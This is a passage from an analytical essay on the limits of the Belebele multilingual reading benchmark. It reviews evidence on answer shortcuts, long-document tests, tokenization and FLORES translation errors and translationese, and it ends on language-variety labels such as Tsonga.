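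A model could do all of this without being able to follow a paragraph of Bemba. It never has to connect one Bemba sentence with the next, work out what a pronoun refers to, or notice that a later sentence qualifies an earlier one. Belebele depends on translation, but its passages do contain several connected sentences in the language being tested.

Ogundepo and colleagues do not claim that AfriQA measures this kind of reading. They distinguish their questions, which people wrote without seeing an answer, from those in reading comprehension tests. AfriQA tests roughly the right abilities for someone building a search tool for Bemba speakers. Testing whether a model can read a Bemba news report would require passages in Bemba, and AfriQA uses English ones because such text is scarce.

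## Short passages and multiple-choice answers

Belebele's passages contain connected sentences, but usually only about four. A person can take in that much text almost at a glance, and some reading skills matter only in longer texts.

One of these is keeping track of people and events. Suppose a newspaper story opens with a clerk named Grace, who approves the sale of some public land. Two pages later, the story identifies the buyer as a firm called Lakeview. The last page mentions in passing that Grace's brother owns Lakeview. Every sentence is easy, but a reader must connect all three facts to explain why the sale looks suspicious, and no four consecutive sentences contain them all.

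Another is noticing contradictions. Suppose the first page of a clinic's annual report states that no patient waited more than two weeks for treatment, but an appendix lists a patient who joined the waiting list on 3 March and started treatment on 9 April. Each page makes sense alone, so a reader has to remember the first page while reading the appendix to notice the contradiction.

Long texts also contain arguments whose parts depend on each other. An author may spend a page explaining a view before rejecting it, and someone who reads only that page will misjudge what the author believes. Readers must also work out which parts of a long text matter, such as the important clauses in a ten-page contract. A Belebele question largely removes this task by pointing to one detail.

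*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tests a wider range of reading skills than Belebele, in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages. Its questions progress from recognising a stated fact to combining information from across a text, drawing inferences and judging the author's purpose. Belebele's questions are deliberately limited to the lower part of this range.

### Getting the answer without close reading

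The answer options can also reduce the need for close reading. In *From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA*, Lynn, Altakrori and colleagues (2024) arranged types of Belebele question on a scale from those that need only simple word matching to those that need knowledge from outside the passage. Several of their example questions can be answered using shortcuts.

One question asks what else people call binary digits. The passage contains the phrase "binary digits - or bits", and "Bits" is one of the options. A model could find "binary digits" in the passage and choose the option that appears nearest to it, without understanding anything else. The shortcut isn't foolproof, because the passage also contains two wrong options, "Values" and "Jargon".

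Another question is about who discovered nuclear magnetic resonance. The options are "Purcell", "Damadian", "Bloch and Purcell", and "Bloch and Damadian". According to the passage, Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell discovered it. A model that connected only Purcell with the discovery could rule out the two options that name Damadian and would then have an even chance of guessing correctly.

World knowledge can make the passage unnecessary. One question asks what the Greek poet Homer was unable to do: hear, walk, see or talk. The passage calls Homer a "blind poet", but a model that had read about Homer elsewhere could answer without the passage.

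Outside knowledge can also make an item harder. One passage dates German influence on northern Estonia to around the 15th century, but the answer options range from 200 to 800 years ago. A model has to convert the century into years ago, so a wrong answer might come from poor arithmetic rather than poor reading.

### Experiments with missing and shuffled text

Researchers measured the effect of such shortcuts on English tests before today's large models existed. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, made altered versions of five tests. In some, they attached a random question to each passage, so that only the passage was useful. In others, they scrambled the passage, so that only the question was. These are some of their results, as percentages:

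| Test | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (common nouns) | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences from a story and fills in a word missing from the next one, choosing from ten candidates. Without the story, a model still found the right noun more than half the time. In Who-did-What, models fill in a missing name in a news article, and they got half of the names right without a usable question.

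CNN and SQuAD held up much better. The CNN test uses codes in place of names, so models can't draw on what they know about famous people. In SQuAD, a model has to pick words out of the passage. Without a real passage, it has little basis for an answer, so part of SQuAD's good result comes from its format.

Kaushik and Lipton also checked whether models needed all 20 sentences of a story. When the missing word was a name, a model scored 22.8% with only the last sentence and 22.6% with all 20. Using only the last sentence lowered its score by a few points on verbs and seven on common nouns, but raised it on prepositions. A longer passage therefore tests longer reading only if the questions depend on distant parts of the text.

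In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, on each of ten English tests and then altered the passages. On average, BERT kept 89.2% of its original score when they removed grammatical words such as "the" and "of", 78.5% when they shuffled the words within each sentence, and 95.4% when they put the sentences in random order. Most of the questions BERT could answer therefore didn't depend on how one sentence led to the next.

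One of the ten tests was RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from exams for learners of English. Like Belebele, it has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. BERT scored 68.8% with the passage, question and options, 41.0% without the passage, and 34.9% with only the options. Sugawara and colleagues also took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and shuffled all the words in the passages. BERT still got 75% right, but people could find a reasonable basis for an answer in only 30%. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests that BERT was using clues that people don't notice.

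The same study suggests that multiple-choice questions can be hard to answer by matching words alone. Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word with a code that showed only its part of speech and whether it had appeared before, so a model could match repeated words but not know what they meant. It still scored 61.2 on SQuAD, but only 26.1 on RACE, about the same as guessing. A right answer in RACE often rephrases the passage, so matching isn't enough. Belebele's annotators also had to use their own words, which should make its questions similarly hard to answer by matching.

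*It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (2025) provides some support for this. In its experiments, giving Llama 3.2 help with the meanings of individual words did not improve the model's Belebele results. The paper suggests that answering reading questions depends less on one or two cue words than sorting texts by topic does, but also that a poor dictionary could explain the result.

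These older results don't transfer directly to Belebele. BERT trained on thousands of questions from each test and could learn the question writers' habits. Belebele has no training questions of its own, and its developers removed items with obvious patterns. But current models can draw on far more world knowledge than BERT could. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) found in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* that automated systems could do significantly better than chance with only part of the passage, or none of it. They attributed this to world knowledge.

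### Belebele without its passages

No published experiment appears to have tested a large model on Belebele's questions without the passages. Bandarkar and colleagues' own checks relied on simple features such as shared words, so they would not reveal that a model already knew about Homer.

*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest multilingual experiment. It tested 12 models on questions about long United Nations reports in the UN's six official languages. Average accuracy was 73% with the report and 31% without it. Without the report, models could still supply well-known facts, such as the 2030 date for malaria targets, but they did much worse on details specific to one report. The paper describes the questions both as multiple choice and as having answers marked in the text, so it is hard to tell how much of the 31% came from guessing.

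*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) reports an even larger difference for Spanish-language questions about Mexican regulations. Models scored 97% to 100% with the relevant text and 16% to 36% without it. When the relevant text was missing, the prompt let models decline to answer, which may have lowered their scores. In a related check on questions without any evidence, two of ten models scored over ten points higher when they had to answer.

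Both tests ask about administrative details that few people would know. Belebele's passages come from news, travel guides and children's non-fiction, so models may remember more of the answers. They could score well above 25% on it without seeing the passages.

If testers knew that score, they could improve on the usual correction for guessing. Let *a* be a model's accuracy with the passage and *c* its accuracy without it. Of the questions the model couldn't otherwise answer, the passage helped it with roughly this share:

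(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the passage and 45% without it. The formula gives (0.80 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 64%. Correcting only for guessing at 25% would give 73%. The formula assumes that the passage never turns a right answer into a wrong one, an assumption that held in the Mexican experiment.

Testers would need to measure *c* separately in each language. Even without a passage, a model has to understand the question and the options before it can use what it knows about Homer. World knowledge therefore probably raises scores most in the languages a model reads well. This effect, rather than how well the model reads the passages, could explain part of the gap between English and Wolof on Belebele.

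### Belebele without its options

Lynn and colleagues tried the opposite change in English and Modern Standard Arabic. They kept Belebele's passages but removed the answer options, so a model had to pick the answer out of the text.

First, software removed questions containing phrases such as "Which of the following" or "According to the passage", which cut the set from 900 to 415. These questions were removed for their wording, and many of them probably do have answers in the text. For example, the question about what insects gain by folding their wings contains "Which of the following", and its passage mentions places to hide.

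Annotators then looked for the shortest run of words that answered each remaining question. They found one for 329 of the 415, or 79%, and rejected the other 86. One rejected question asks which country a politician named Ma studied law in. The passage mentions Harvard Law School but doesn't name the country. The annotators marked 44 of the 329 as difficult because a reader had to recognise a paraphrase, work out what a phrase referred to or use outside knowledge.

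A model trained to extract answers scored an F1 of 90.6 on SQuAD but only 71.0 on the English version of these 329 questions. Without the 44 difficult ones, it scored 76.6. The gap is evidence that Belebele requires more than copying words from a passage, though some of it comes from scoring. For the question about Homer, annotators marked "blind poet" as the answer, so a model that answered "blind" would get an F1 of only 67.

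Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether a model can answer without options. One Belebele question asks which statement about a suspect is not true, and it has no definite answer without the four statements to compare. In everyday use, people ask a model questions without giving it a list that includes the right answer.

### Multilingual tests on long documents

Since 2025, several groups have tested models on much longer texts in more than one language. They measure length in tokens, and many models accept at least 128,000 tokens at once, enough for a book.

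*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) introduces ONERULER, a benchmark that covers 26 languages at lengths of 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most of its tasks involve finding a "needle", a sentence planted in a book. The needle gives a "magic number" for a certain word, and the model has to report that number. Native speakers translated the instructions, and each language had its own book.

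On the single-needle task with 8,000-token inputs, accuracy was 11 points higher in the five languages with the most Wikipedia articles than in the five with the fewest. With 128,000-token inputs, the difference was 34 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may use little text in low-resource languages when they train models to handle long inputs. They didn't test this explanation.

Across the needle tasks at the two longest lengths, models did best in Polish, at 88%. English came sixth, at 83.9%, and Chinese was fourth from the bottom, at 62.1%, so the amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the scores. The books differed between languages, and some may have made the needle easier to find.

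Some errors also had little to do with reading the book. The prompt told models to answer "none" if the number didn't exist, and that instruction reduced accuracy by 32% at the longest text length. Models often answered "none" when the number was there. With a Korean book of 128,000 tokens, average accuracy rose from 61% to 78% when the instructions were in English instead of Korean.

Finding a planted number is a very limited kind of reading. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) introduces MLRBench, a test designed to make models connect facts. It uses simple stories in which people move around a house and carry objects, and scatters the sentences of each story through up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. The test covers English and six other languages, including Hindi and Arabic.

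The only model tested was a small one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In English, when it reasoned step by step, its accuracy at finding a single fact fell from 76% in texts of 16,000 tokens to 42% in texts of 128,000. On questions that required chaining several facts together, its accuracy fell from 30% to 8% in English and from 9% to 1% in Hindi.

On MLRBench, the gap between English and the other languages shrank with length instead of growing. Averaged over the methods Hengle and colleagues tried, the English score fell from 56.5% at 4,000 tokens to 46.7% at 32,000 or more. The average for the other six languages fell from about 43% to 37%, which reduced the gap from about 14 points to 9. English had more room to fall because scores in the other languages were already low.

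Translation errors may also have widened the gap at every length. Hengle and colleagues translated the stories with Google Translate, one sentence at a time. In the Spanish version of their printed example, "Daniel picked up the football there" became "Santiago aprendió a jugar al fútbol allí" ("Santiago learned to play football there"). The question asks where the football was, so a fluent Spanish reader could easily get it wrong.

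Other tests use real documents, but in fewer languages. *LC-Eval* (Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues, 2025) covers English and Arabic, with texts from 4,000 to over 128,000 tokens. Its tasks include checking claims and answering questions from several documents. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 English and Chinese items of up to 256,000 tokens. It found that models usually couldn't make good use of texts as long as their developers advertised, and that the usable length differed between the two languages.

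MGAL, the test based on United Nations reports, uses texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and comes closest to testing argument structure. In one task, Li and colleagues removed a sentence and asked models to choose the missing one. Average accuracy was 21%, compared with 73% for questions about details. Models often chose a sentence on the right subject that didn't fit the argument, such as an example where the paragraph needed a general statement. The size of the drop is uncertain because a separate breakdown in the paper gives much higher figures for some models, including 53% instead of 31% for GPT-5.

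Language made little difference to the best models on questions about details. GPT-5 scored 81.3% in English and 78.5% in Arabic. But all six languages have plenty of digital text. Of these five tests, only ONERULER includes African languages other than Arabic (Swahili and Sesotho), and it mostly tests whether models can find numbers planted in a text. The models tested on it are also old. There is still very little evidence on whether models can follow a long document in a low-resource language.

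### The same text in more tokens

Another drawback of long texts is that they take more tokens in some languages than in others. A tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, usually keeps common English words whole but tends to split words into more pieces in languages that were rare in the data its developers used. The average number of tokens per word can therefore be much higher in Tamil than in English.

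The token count also depends on the model. Kim and colleagues found that one Tamil document came to 42,124 tokens with the tokenizer for Google's Gemini and 103,990 with the one for Qwen, a Chinese model. A limit of 128,000 tokens would fit three such documents with Gemini's tokenizer but only one with Qwen's.

For their main results, Kim and colleagues gave every language the same number of tokens, so models had less text to search in languages that need more tokens per word. Longer token sequences therefore can't explain why the gap between languages grew. When they instead gave every model the same text, their conclusions about models and languages hardly changed.

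Belebele barely tests the effect of some languages needing more tokens per word. Even at ten tokens per word, a 79-word passage would be only 790 tokens, far below the context limit of any current model. A long report in Tamil may reach that limit much sooner than the same report in English.

### The case for short items and fixed options

A defender of Belebele could reply that short passages are useful because they separate language from memory and reasoning. If a model fails on a long Swahili document, the cause may be weak Swahili or a general difficulty with long texts. In one ONERULER task, for example, models must find the ten most common words in a long list, and they averaged only 36.4% on the easier version in English. A low Swahili score on that task would be weak evidence that a model's Swahili is poor.

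Longer passages might not make the questions harder either. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues had crowdworkers write multiple-choice questions on English passages from seven kinds of source. They found that passage length had no significant effect on difficulty.

The reply is sound if the aim is to measure how well a model understands a few sentences. It works less well for claims about understanding a language, because following a long text depends partly on knowing the language. In Swahili, for example, a short prefix on the verb can stand for the subject, and the same prefix means both "he" and "she". A reader may go several sentences without seeing a name and has to keep track of who is acting. A model could understand individual Swahili sentences well and still lose track over several pages, but a four-sentence passage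 gives it few chances to make that mistake.

Testers can separate the effects of length and language without keeping passages short by giving a model the same long document in English and in Swahili, with the same questions. The English score shows how well the model handles length, and the difference between the scores is mostly due to language, provided the translation is good. Li and colleagues could make such comparisons because the United Nations publishes its reports in six languages, but few low-resource languages have a similar collection.

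The argument for multiple choice has better support. Bandarkar and colleagues worried about scoring exact words fairly across languages, and the results from Lynn and colleagues support their concern. Arabic attaches words such as "and" and "the" to the following word, so they stay in an extracted answer. By exact match, the extraction model scored 50.5% in English and 40.7% in Arabic, a gap of about 10 points. When Lynn and colleagues ignored common grammatical words, the same answers scored 60.2% and 46.2%, and the gap grew to 14 points. With four fixed options, the choice of scoring rule could not have changed the gap like this.

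## Translated text: errors that lower scores and English traces that raise them

The Arabic passages that Lynn and colleagues used were translated from English, like every non-English passage in Belebele. A mistranslated sentence may lower a score by leaving a question with no answer, while wording that stays close to English may raise it by helping a model that learned mostly from English text.

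Lin and colleagues express this as a sum. For a given model and language:

score on translated items − score on natural items = *G* − *L*

The natural items are the same questions, worded as a native writer would word them. *G* is the gain from English cues that survive translation, which Lin and colleagues call the "Translation Tax". *L* is the loss from distorted meaning.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test translated into Zulu. If traces of English raised its score by 5 points and translation errors lowered it by 2, it would have scored 77% on questions originally written in Zulu. If the traces raised it by 1 point and the errors lowered it by 8, it would have scored 87%. We can't tell from the published score whether the test overstates or understates the model's Zulu, and nobody has written the original Zulu questions needed to find out.

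Translation errors and English traces may both affect scores most in low-resource languages. Errors are probably more common where experienced translators are scarce, and English traces should help most when a model is much better at English than at the language being tested.

### Errors in the FLORES sentences

*Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) checked translations of the first 50 sentences of FLORES+, the maintained version of FLORES-200, in four languages. One native speaker of each language compared the translations with the English, labelled any errors and graded them as minor, major or critical. The speakers judged 34 of the 50 translations correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar.

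The FLORES developers had accepted translations that scored at least 90% for quality, but they did not explain in detail how they calculated the score. Taguchi and colleagues therefore made up their own formula:

quality = (3*C* + 2*m* + *M*) / 3*N*

Here *C* is the number of correct sentences, *m* the number with minor errors, *M* the number with major errors and *N* the total. Sentences with critical errors score zero. Jinghpaw scored 40%, with one correct sentence and 13 with critical errors. Those figures imply 21 with minor errors and 15 with major ones. South Azerbaijani scored 64%, Twi 70% and Japanese 76%.

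All four are well below 90%, but the FLORES developers may have used a more lenient formula. Taguchi and colleagues also tried dividing the errors, weighted by severity, by the number of words. By that measure, Twi scored 94% and would have passed, but Jinghpaw (71%), Japanese (83%) and South Azerbaijani (86%) still fell short.

Some of these errors would hardly affect a reading test. In South Azerbaijani, 29 of the 50 sentences had spelling errors, and the annotator reported that an invisible character used to separate certain letters was often missing. A fluent reader could usually still follow the text.

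The Jinghpaw errors were more serious. In one English sentence, police who had to balance the right to protest against the growing traffic asked protesters to move back onto the pavement. In the Jinghpaw version, unnamed people tell others to move sideways and "to organize the houses that blocked the way". If a test asked why the police wanted the protesters to move, a fluent Jinghpaw reader could not find the answer.

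Some problems come from using English web pages as the source, and better translators could not have solved them. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no widely accepted word for a "pit stop" in motor racing or a "net point" in tennis. Jinghpaw also has no native word for spring, because the region where people speak it doesn't have four seasons. In such cases, a translator has to borrow a word, explain the idea or choose something roughly similar. A test written in Jinghpaw would rarely have this problem.

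Taguchi and colleagues also tested whether a system could earn credit by copying only names. They had GPT-4o pick out the names in each English sentence and submitted these as the translation, followed by the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid a penalty for short answers. They scored the results with BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version. The average across languages written in Latin letters was 0.29, which is almost nothing on BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100, the scale used for the paper's other results. Taguchi and colleagues nevertheless treat the score as a sign that the benchmark rewards copying.

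Their training experiment is stronger evidence of a problem. A version of the translation model NLLB scored 13.95 BLEU on FLORES+ when translating from Jinghpaw to English, but only 2.29 on a collection of Jinghpaw narratives. After further training on such narratives, it scored 12.95 on them and 5.48 on FLORES+. Stories and news reports use different vocabulary, so some of these differences would appear in any language. Still, FLORES+ scores were a poor guide to how well the model handled text that Jinghpaw speakers produced themselves.

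A year earlier, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues had reviewed much more of the dataset in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024). Volunteers corrected the sentences in their native languages: Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga (Tsonga) and Zulu. In Hausa, the American organisation Planned Parenthood had become "Iyayen Tsararru", from the words for "parents" and "planned". In the Zulu version of a news report, the name of the London street Whitehall had been translated word for word.

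One Northern Sotho sentence implied that a girl named Nadia was both the baby being born and the patient having the Caesarean section. A model could understand this sentence perfectly and still give the wrong answer when asked who had the operation.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that software had produced a significant part of the Hausa text, because some of the odd word choices matched Google Translate's. They corrected 63% of the sentences in one half of the Hausa data and only 7% in the other. They don't explain this difference. Different translators may have worked on the two halves, or the reviewers may have been stricter with one half.

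Small spelling mistakes can also change a word's meaning. In Yoruba, "igbá" is a calabash, "igba" is the number 200 and "ìgbà" means time. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed checked the Yoruba text in an earlier version of FLORES and found 12.4% incorrect tone marks and 5.29% spelling errors (*Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages*, 2022).

Most of the languages in these audits are also in Belebele. The table combines both halves of the data where Abdulmumin and colleagues checked both:

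| Language | Sentences checked | Sentences with errors | In Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw | 50 | 98% | Yes |
| South Azerbaijani | 50 | 76% | No |
| Asante Twi | 50 | 46% | No |
| Hausa | 2,009 | 35% | Yes |
| Japanese | 50 | 32% | Yes |
| Zulu | 2,009 | 21% | Yes |
| Xitsonga | 1,012 | 8% | Yes |
| Northern Sotho | 2,009 | 6% | Yes |

The percentages do not reliably rank the translations, because the teams used different standards and Taguchi and colleagues had only one annotator per language. For example, they do not show that the Japanese text is worse than the Xitsonga. The audits also leave out other faults, such as Arabic dialect versions that are nearly identical to Standard Arabic.

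More importantly, the audits measured errors in FLORES sentences, not their effect on Belebele accuracy. Belebele's passages come from the same public parts of FLORES, but none of these teams tested models on Belebele before and after correcting the text. If 21% of Zulu sentences had an error and the errors were spread at random, about 60% of four-sentence passages would contain at least one. But most of these errors would not affect the answer, because a question usually depends on one or two details.

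### What a translation error costs

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) estimated how much translation errors lower scores on other tests. They used questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Eight models answered each question in English and in translation, and language models marked the translation errors.

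One Danish question asked about a car's stopping time instead of its stopping distance. A Slovenian version changed feet to metres without changing the numbers, which made the calculation wrong.

The researchers then compared translations with and without errors, adjusting for the language, the test, the model, flaws in the English original and whether the model had answered the English version correctly. A model was 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error. When GPT-5.2 did the marking, the drop was 6.76 points and 63% of the translated answers involved a faulty item, so the overall loss was about 0.63 × 6.76, or 4.3 points.

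This is a correlation, so something else about the faulty items might explain part of the loss. The marking was also imprecise, since even GPT-5.2, the best marker, often disagreed with professional translators about which words were wrong. And the figure may not apply to Belebele, which was translated by people. An error in Jinghpaw that removes half of a sentence's meaning probably lowers scores more than a clumsy phrase in German.

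Errors can also make a score gap between languages look like a weakness in the models. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found a consistent gap on MGSM, a translated mathematics test, even for languages with plenty of digital text. They found that several translation errors in the test and inconsistent ways of extracting the final answer from a model's output had distorted the gap.

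### English word order and borrowed words

A translation can be free of errors and still read like a translation. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (Keinan and Tsarfaty, 2026) describes translationese as simpler and more literal than original writing, and closer to the source in structure.

Word order can show that a text was translated from English. An English writer might write "She stayed at home because it was raining". A Chinese writer would more often give the reason first, but a translator may keep the English order, which is also grammatical in Chinese. Unnecessary words are another sign. The Hebrew verb "ahavti" means "I loved" on its own, because its ending marks the subject, but a translator who follows the English closely may add the pronoun and write "ani ahavti".

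Literal phrasing can include borrowed words. Northern Sotho has its own term for a pavement, "tsela ya maoto", but the FLORES translators wrote "pabamente". Abdulmumin and colleagues counted this as a fault, but it probably helps a model with good English and poor Northern Sotho, because "pabamente" looks like "pavement".

Belebele's rule that questions must match the wording of the FLORES passages may have added to the effect. Bandarkar and colleagues cite the TyDi QA developers' warning that forcing translations to match in this way could increase translationese, but kept the rule for comparability.

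### Models trained on translations

These examples suggest how English traces might raise scores, but they don't show that they do. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) found that traces of translation had lowered some scores and raised others on XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another.

Scores were lower because translators had worked on the two sentences of each pair separately, so a word that appeared in both English sentences might become two different words. A Spanish translator might write "coche" for "car" in one sentence and "auto" in the other.

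Models had learned from English examples that when two sentences share many words, one usually implies the other. When the sentences shared fewer words in translation, the models chose "implies" too rarely. It was the correct answer for one third of the pairs in every language, but XLM-R, a multilingual model trained for the task in English, chose it for 32.4% of the English pairs and only 27.0% of the pairs in other languages. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that XNLI had understated the model's ability in other languages.

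Training XLM-R on translated examples instead of the original English raised its average accuracy on XNLI from 81.0% to about 83%. Software translated the English training data into Spanish or Finnish and, in some versions, back into English. XNLI includes Spanish but not Finnish, yet training in Finnish worked as well as training in Spanish. Practice in the languages of the test was therefore not the main reason for the gain.

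To find out whether the gain depended on translated test items, the researchers had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish. The models trained on translations scored between 80.8% and 81.4% on these pairs, and the model trained on original English scored 81.0%, so the advantage had disappeared. It returned when professional translators put the Spanish pairs into English. Training on translations had made the models better at translated text but had not clearly improved their performance on text that Spanish speakers had written.

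Belebele's results may include a similar effect. XLM-V averaged 60.2% after training on machine-translated questions, compared with 55.6% after training on English ones. The translated questions also raised its English score by 1.6 points, so not all of the gain came from the translated languages. The rest could reflect better knowledge of those languages or more familiarity with translated text. Telling these apart would require a version of Belebele written without translation.

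However, the mismatch between separately translated sentences is probably not a big problem in Belebele. Artetxe and colleagues found only small, inconsistent effects on the reading test XQuAD, where scores changed from 79.0 to between 78.7 and 79.5. XQuAD's translators kept the wording consistent by working on the passages and questions together, and Belebele's matching rule had the same effect.

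Keinan and Tsarfaty see a wider problem when developers use translations for both training and testing. A model may learn patterns specific to translated Hebrew and do well on a test that has the same patterns. Readers can't tell from its score whether it has learned Hebrew or learned to handle translations.

They built a test from existing Hebrew text, taking its pairs from question-answering, summarisation and paraphrasing datasets. For example, they turned a question and its correct answer into a statement that the original passage implied. They then trained six text-generating models on 15,000 examples translated from English and tested them on both translated examples and the new test.

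On the translated test, the models gained an average of 20.3 points out of 100. On the native test, the three models with the lowest initial scores gained between 1 and 19 points, while the three strongest lost between 26 and 29. After the training, the strongest models labeled 59% to 75% of the unrelated pairs as contradictory, up from only 2% to 3% before.

Translationese may not be the cause of this large failure. In the native test, an "unrelated" pair combined sentences from two different documents about similar subjects. The translated training data may have separated unrelated pairs from contradictory ones differently, and Keinan and Tsarfaty didn't test which was better. Training on one translated Hebrew test also raised scores on another by only 7.4 points, so skills transferred poorly even between translations. The results are good evidence that a high score on one test may not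 carry over to another, but weaker evidence that translation is the reason.

### A Chinese audit with four comparisons

Lin and colleagues tried to measure the effect of English cues in Chinese tests. They made four comparisons using 100 questions from Belebele and 228 from MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

A language model translated the Chinese questions back into English, and three OpenAI models answered both the original English version and the new one. The round-trip translation was meant to remove some English cues, so a lower score on the new version might show how much those cues had helped.

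After the researchers removed poor translations, scores on the original English were 2.2 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 4.4. This result depends on including GPT-5.4-mini, which often returned an empty answer. Without that model, the difference was 1.5 points and the interval included zero (−0.8 to 3.9).

On Belebele, the differences were close to zero. GPT-4o got two more questions right in the original English than in the back-translation, GPT-5.4-mini got one more, and GPT-4o-mini got the same number right in both. With at most 87 questions per model, these results can't rule out an effect of a few points.

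The comparison is also indirect, because the models read English both times. Two rounds of translation are likely to introduce errors, so scores could fall even if English cues never helped with the Chinese version. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the estimate as a noisy upper limit.

The second comparison tested whether the difference between the two English versions was larger for questions with more obvious English cues. The plan had called for at least two bilingual people to rate the cues, but a language model did it instead. It rated 30 questions, 26 of which could be used. GPT-4o showed no difference between the versions on 25 of those 26, so there was almost no variation for the ratings to explain.

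**Using native exam questions.** Lin and colleagues next compared scores on translated MMMLU with scores on the Chinese part of INCLUDE, a test that takes its questions from local exams. If English cues helped, models should do better on the translated questions. These are the scores, as percentages:

| Model | Translated MMMLU | Native INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 64.5 |
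| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.3 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 72.7 | 85.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

The three OpenAI models scored slightly higher on the translated test, but the differences could be due to chance. Two of the three Chinese models scored much higher on the native one. Translated wording may have lowered their scores, or they may have learned more about the subjects of Chinese exams. Because the two tests have different questions, the scores can't show which explanation is right.

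**Rewriting the Chinese.** Only the last comparison changed how natural the Chinese was while keeping the content the same. A language model rewrote 119 translated MMMLU questions in more natural Chinese, with instructions to preserve the meaning, answer and difficulty. Across five models, scores rose by 2.5 points (interval −1.7 to 7.1). The researchers left out a sixth model, GLM-4.5, because only about a third of its answers were readable.

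The average gain came only from the questions that Lin and colleagues classed as having heavy English residue, where scores rose by 10.3 points. Scores fell by 1.5 points on the questions with little residue.

The models did better once the English traces were gone, which suggests that the traces had lowered scores rather than raised them. The awkward wording had apparently made the questions harder. The equation at the start has no obvious term for this effect, since wording can be awkward without distorting the meaning.

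The way the researchers grouped the questions also weakens the result. They classed a question as having heavy residue if all three OpenAI models got it right in English and at least one got it wrong in Chinese, without anyone reading the Chinese to check. Some of those mistakes were probably bad luck, and a second attempt would correct a few of them even without better wording. All three models had already answered the low-residue questions correctly in Chinese, so their scores on these could only stay the same or fall. Rerunning the unchanged Chinese questions would have shown how much of the difference came from this grouping.

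Two people checked 50 of the rewritten questions, and both accepted 46. On those 46, the overall gain shrank to 0.9 points. The gain in the heavy-residue group was 12.5 points, but the interval ran from 0 to 28.1.

Lin and colleagues conclude that no single correction can turn a translated score into a natural one, and their results support this. The results are weak evidence on the size or direction of translation's effect in other languages, because the study covers one language pair, the samples are small, and the rewriting experiment included no Belebele passages. Chinese also has many experienced translators and a great deal of digital text, so the effects of translation errors and English traces could both be very different in Jinghpaw or Zulu.

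### Two translations of the same Belebele questions

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) has more direct evidence about Belebele. It reports 25 models' average scores on the same questions in English (98.8%), in Belebele's own human translation (94.1%) and in a new translation by a language model (97.7%). The new translation therefore removed about three quarters of the gap with English. XNLI showed the same pattern, with 91.2% in English, 81.2% on the human translation and 87.1% on the new one.

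The paper suggests that language models stay closer to the English when they translate, which makes the text easier for other models. If so, *G* is larger in the new version, and a developer who translates a test this way will overstate how well models read other languages. But the new version may also contain fewer mistakes than the FLORES text, which would make *L* smaller and mean that the human-translated Belebele has been understating what models can do.

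Either explanation could account for the extra 3.6 points, and the averages can't show which one does. Native speakers could check the questions that models got right only in the new version. If the human translations of those questions usually contain a mistake that affects the answer, the models had been losing marks because of translators' errors. If those translations are accurate and natural, the models probably needed wording closer to English.

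## One language label for several varieties

Even an accurate, natural translation has to use one variety of a language. The Tsonga in FLORES, and therefore in Belebele, is the South African variety, as Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026) point out in *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*. About 1.8 million people in southern Mozambique speak a related variety, Xichangana, with different spelling and partly different vocabulary. Belebele labels its Tsonga text tso_Latn, which does not distinguish the two.

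In a label like "tso_Latn", "tso" is the three-letter code for Tsonga in an international standard, and "Latn" stands for the Latin script. The label doesn't specify region, dialect, spelling system or level of formality. A translator has to choose all of these, so the text is always more specific than its label.

The missing details matter once somebody reports a score. Suppose a model gets 80% on tso_Latn, and its developer reports 80% "in Tsonga" and lists Tsonga as a supported language. A school in Maputo might reasonably assume that includes Xichangana, although nobody tested the model on it.

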